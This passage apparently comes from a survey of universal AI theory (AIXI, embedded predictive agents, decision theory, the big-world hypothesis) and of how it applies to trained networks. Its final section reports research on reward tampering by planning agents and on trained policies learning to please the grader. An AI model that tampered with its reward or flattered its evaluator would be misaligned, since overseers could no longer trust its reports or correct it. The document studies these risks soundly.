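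Rescaling the predictions solves the problem for deterministic environments. If the mixture gives a probability of 0.6 to a 1, 0.1 to a 0 and 0.3 to no further output, rescaling raises the first two to about 0.86 and 0.14. After rescaling, the predicted probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance. In the negative result, an adversary can choose the actions. Joint AIXI may never choose those actions, so it might still behave well.

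*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the need for this worst case by including the agent's own behaviour in the hypothesis class. Each hypothesis is a universe that assigns probabilities to both the percepts and the agent's actions. Reflective oracles make the class wide enough to contain the agent's actual universe. The paper proves that the agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the universe contains other learning agents.

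Because each universe includes the agent, the agent's choices are evidence about the rest of that universe. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

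If the other player is a similar agent that makes the same choice with probability 0.9, cooperating has an expected reward of 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, while defecting has 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.4. An embedded agent therefore cooperates, as it would for any probability above 5/7. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it defects even against an exact copy of itself.

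The universal prior encourages such reasoning because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, the description of a universe with two copies has to include it only once, while two unrelated agents of that size would take 2,000 bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents with a grain of truth converge to policies that are nearly optimal given their beliefs about themselves and each other. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes.

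Treating actions as evidence can also mislead. The network that learned about the levers from informed experts, for example, wrongly treated its own pull of the right lever as evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the inference is sound because both players run similar programs.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents its agents as a theoretical model of agents built on language models, which also predict actions and percepts together. The match is loose because developers typically use the trained predictor as the starting point for a policy, which they then improve with model-free methods that learn from past outcomes. They do not use the predictor to forecast how other agents will change.

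### A world bigger than the agent

Even an agent that predicts itself may be too limited to predict its world. According to the big-world hypothesis, an agent should keep adapting because it lacks the capacity to learn a final solution. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

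An agent can be part of its environment in Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet the grid can run any program. The agent is a finite group of cells, some of which serve as its inputs, outputs and memory. If the memory has 100 cells, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. The next 200 cells around it have 2²⁰⁰, so the agent cannot track them exactly. Adding memory makes the agent larger, but the infinite grid still has more cells outside it than it can track.

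Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces an environment with infinitely many states that it can only partly observe. They also propose a goal, "interactivity", that involves no external reward. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, the score is the prediction error of a copy of the agent that has stopped learning, minus the agent's own error. An agent that stops learning therefore scores zero, and an agent's capacity limits its maximum score.

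Deep networks with non-linear layers did not sustain this score well. Deep linear networks, which leave out the non-linear functions, sustained higher scores as their capacity grew. Linear networks can represent far fewer functions, so their advantage is presumably that they keep learning better. The test is artificial because the agent generates the experience it has to predict, and the result may not carry over to tasks with a fixed goal.

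### What carries over to a trained network

A trained network is computable, so a computable world can contain it, and it avoids AIXI's main obstacle to representing itself. But a network is smaller than any world that includes it, so it can only model itself and its surroundings roughly. AIXI has no size limit, so its guarantees do not cover what an agent should remember or forget.

Networks can also learn about their own destruction in a way that AIXI, which has only one history, cannot. If an anvil ends one of a thousand simulated runs, the low return from that run can change the weights that all later runs use. Training could also help in the game with the heated processor, if a language model can choose how long to reason and learns that shorter reasoning brings more reward. After training, a network that meets a danger unlike any it has experienced is no better protected than AIXI.

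Q-learning's target, like AIXI's formula, assumes that the agent will take the best next action, even if damage or an operator often forces a different one. Methods that learn from actual returns take such interference into account.

Cohen's conclusion about tampering applies most directly to networks that plan for reward. If the model inside an agent like MuZero correctly predicted that tampering would raise its reward, the agent's search would favour tampering. A policy network without a search has no built-in aim of raising reward, and its behaviour depends on which tendencies training has strengthened. Højmark and colleagues show that these can include a tendency to please the grader.

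The planning horizon also affects how far the conclusion applies. For an agent that weighs hypotheses as AIXI does, with a discount factor of 0.99, the test with the paper is worthwhile only if the proximal model is at most six bits longer than the distal one. With a factor of 0.9999, the limit is thirteen bits.
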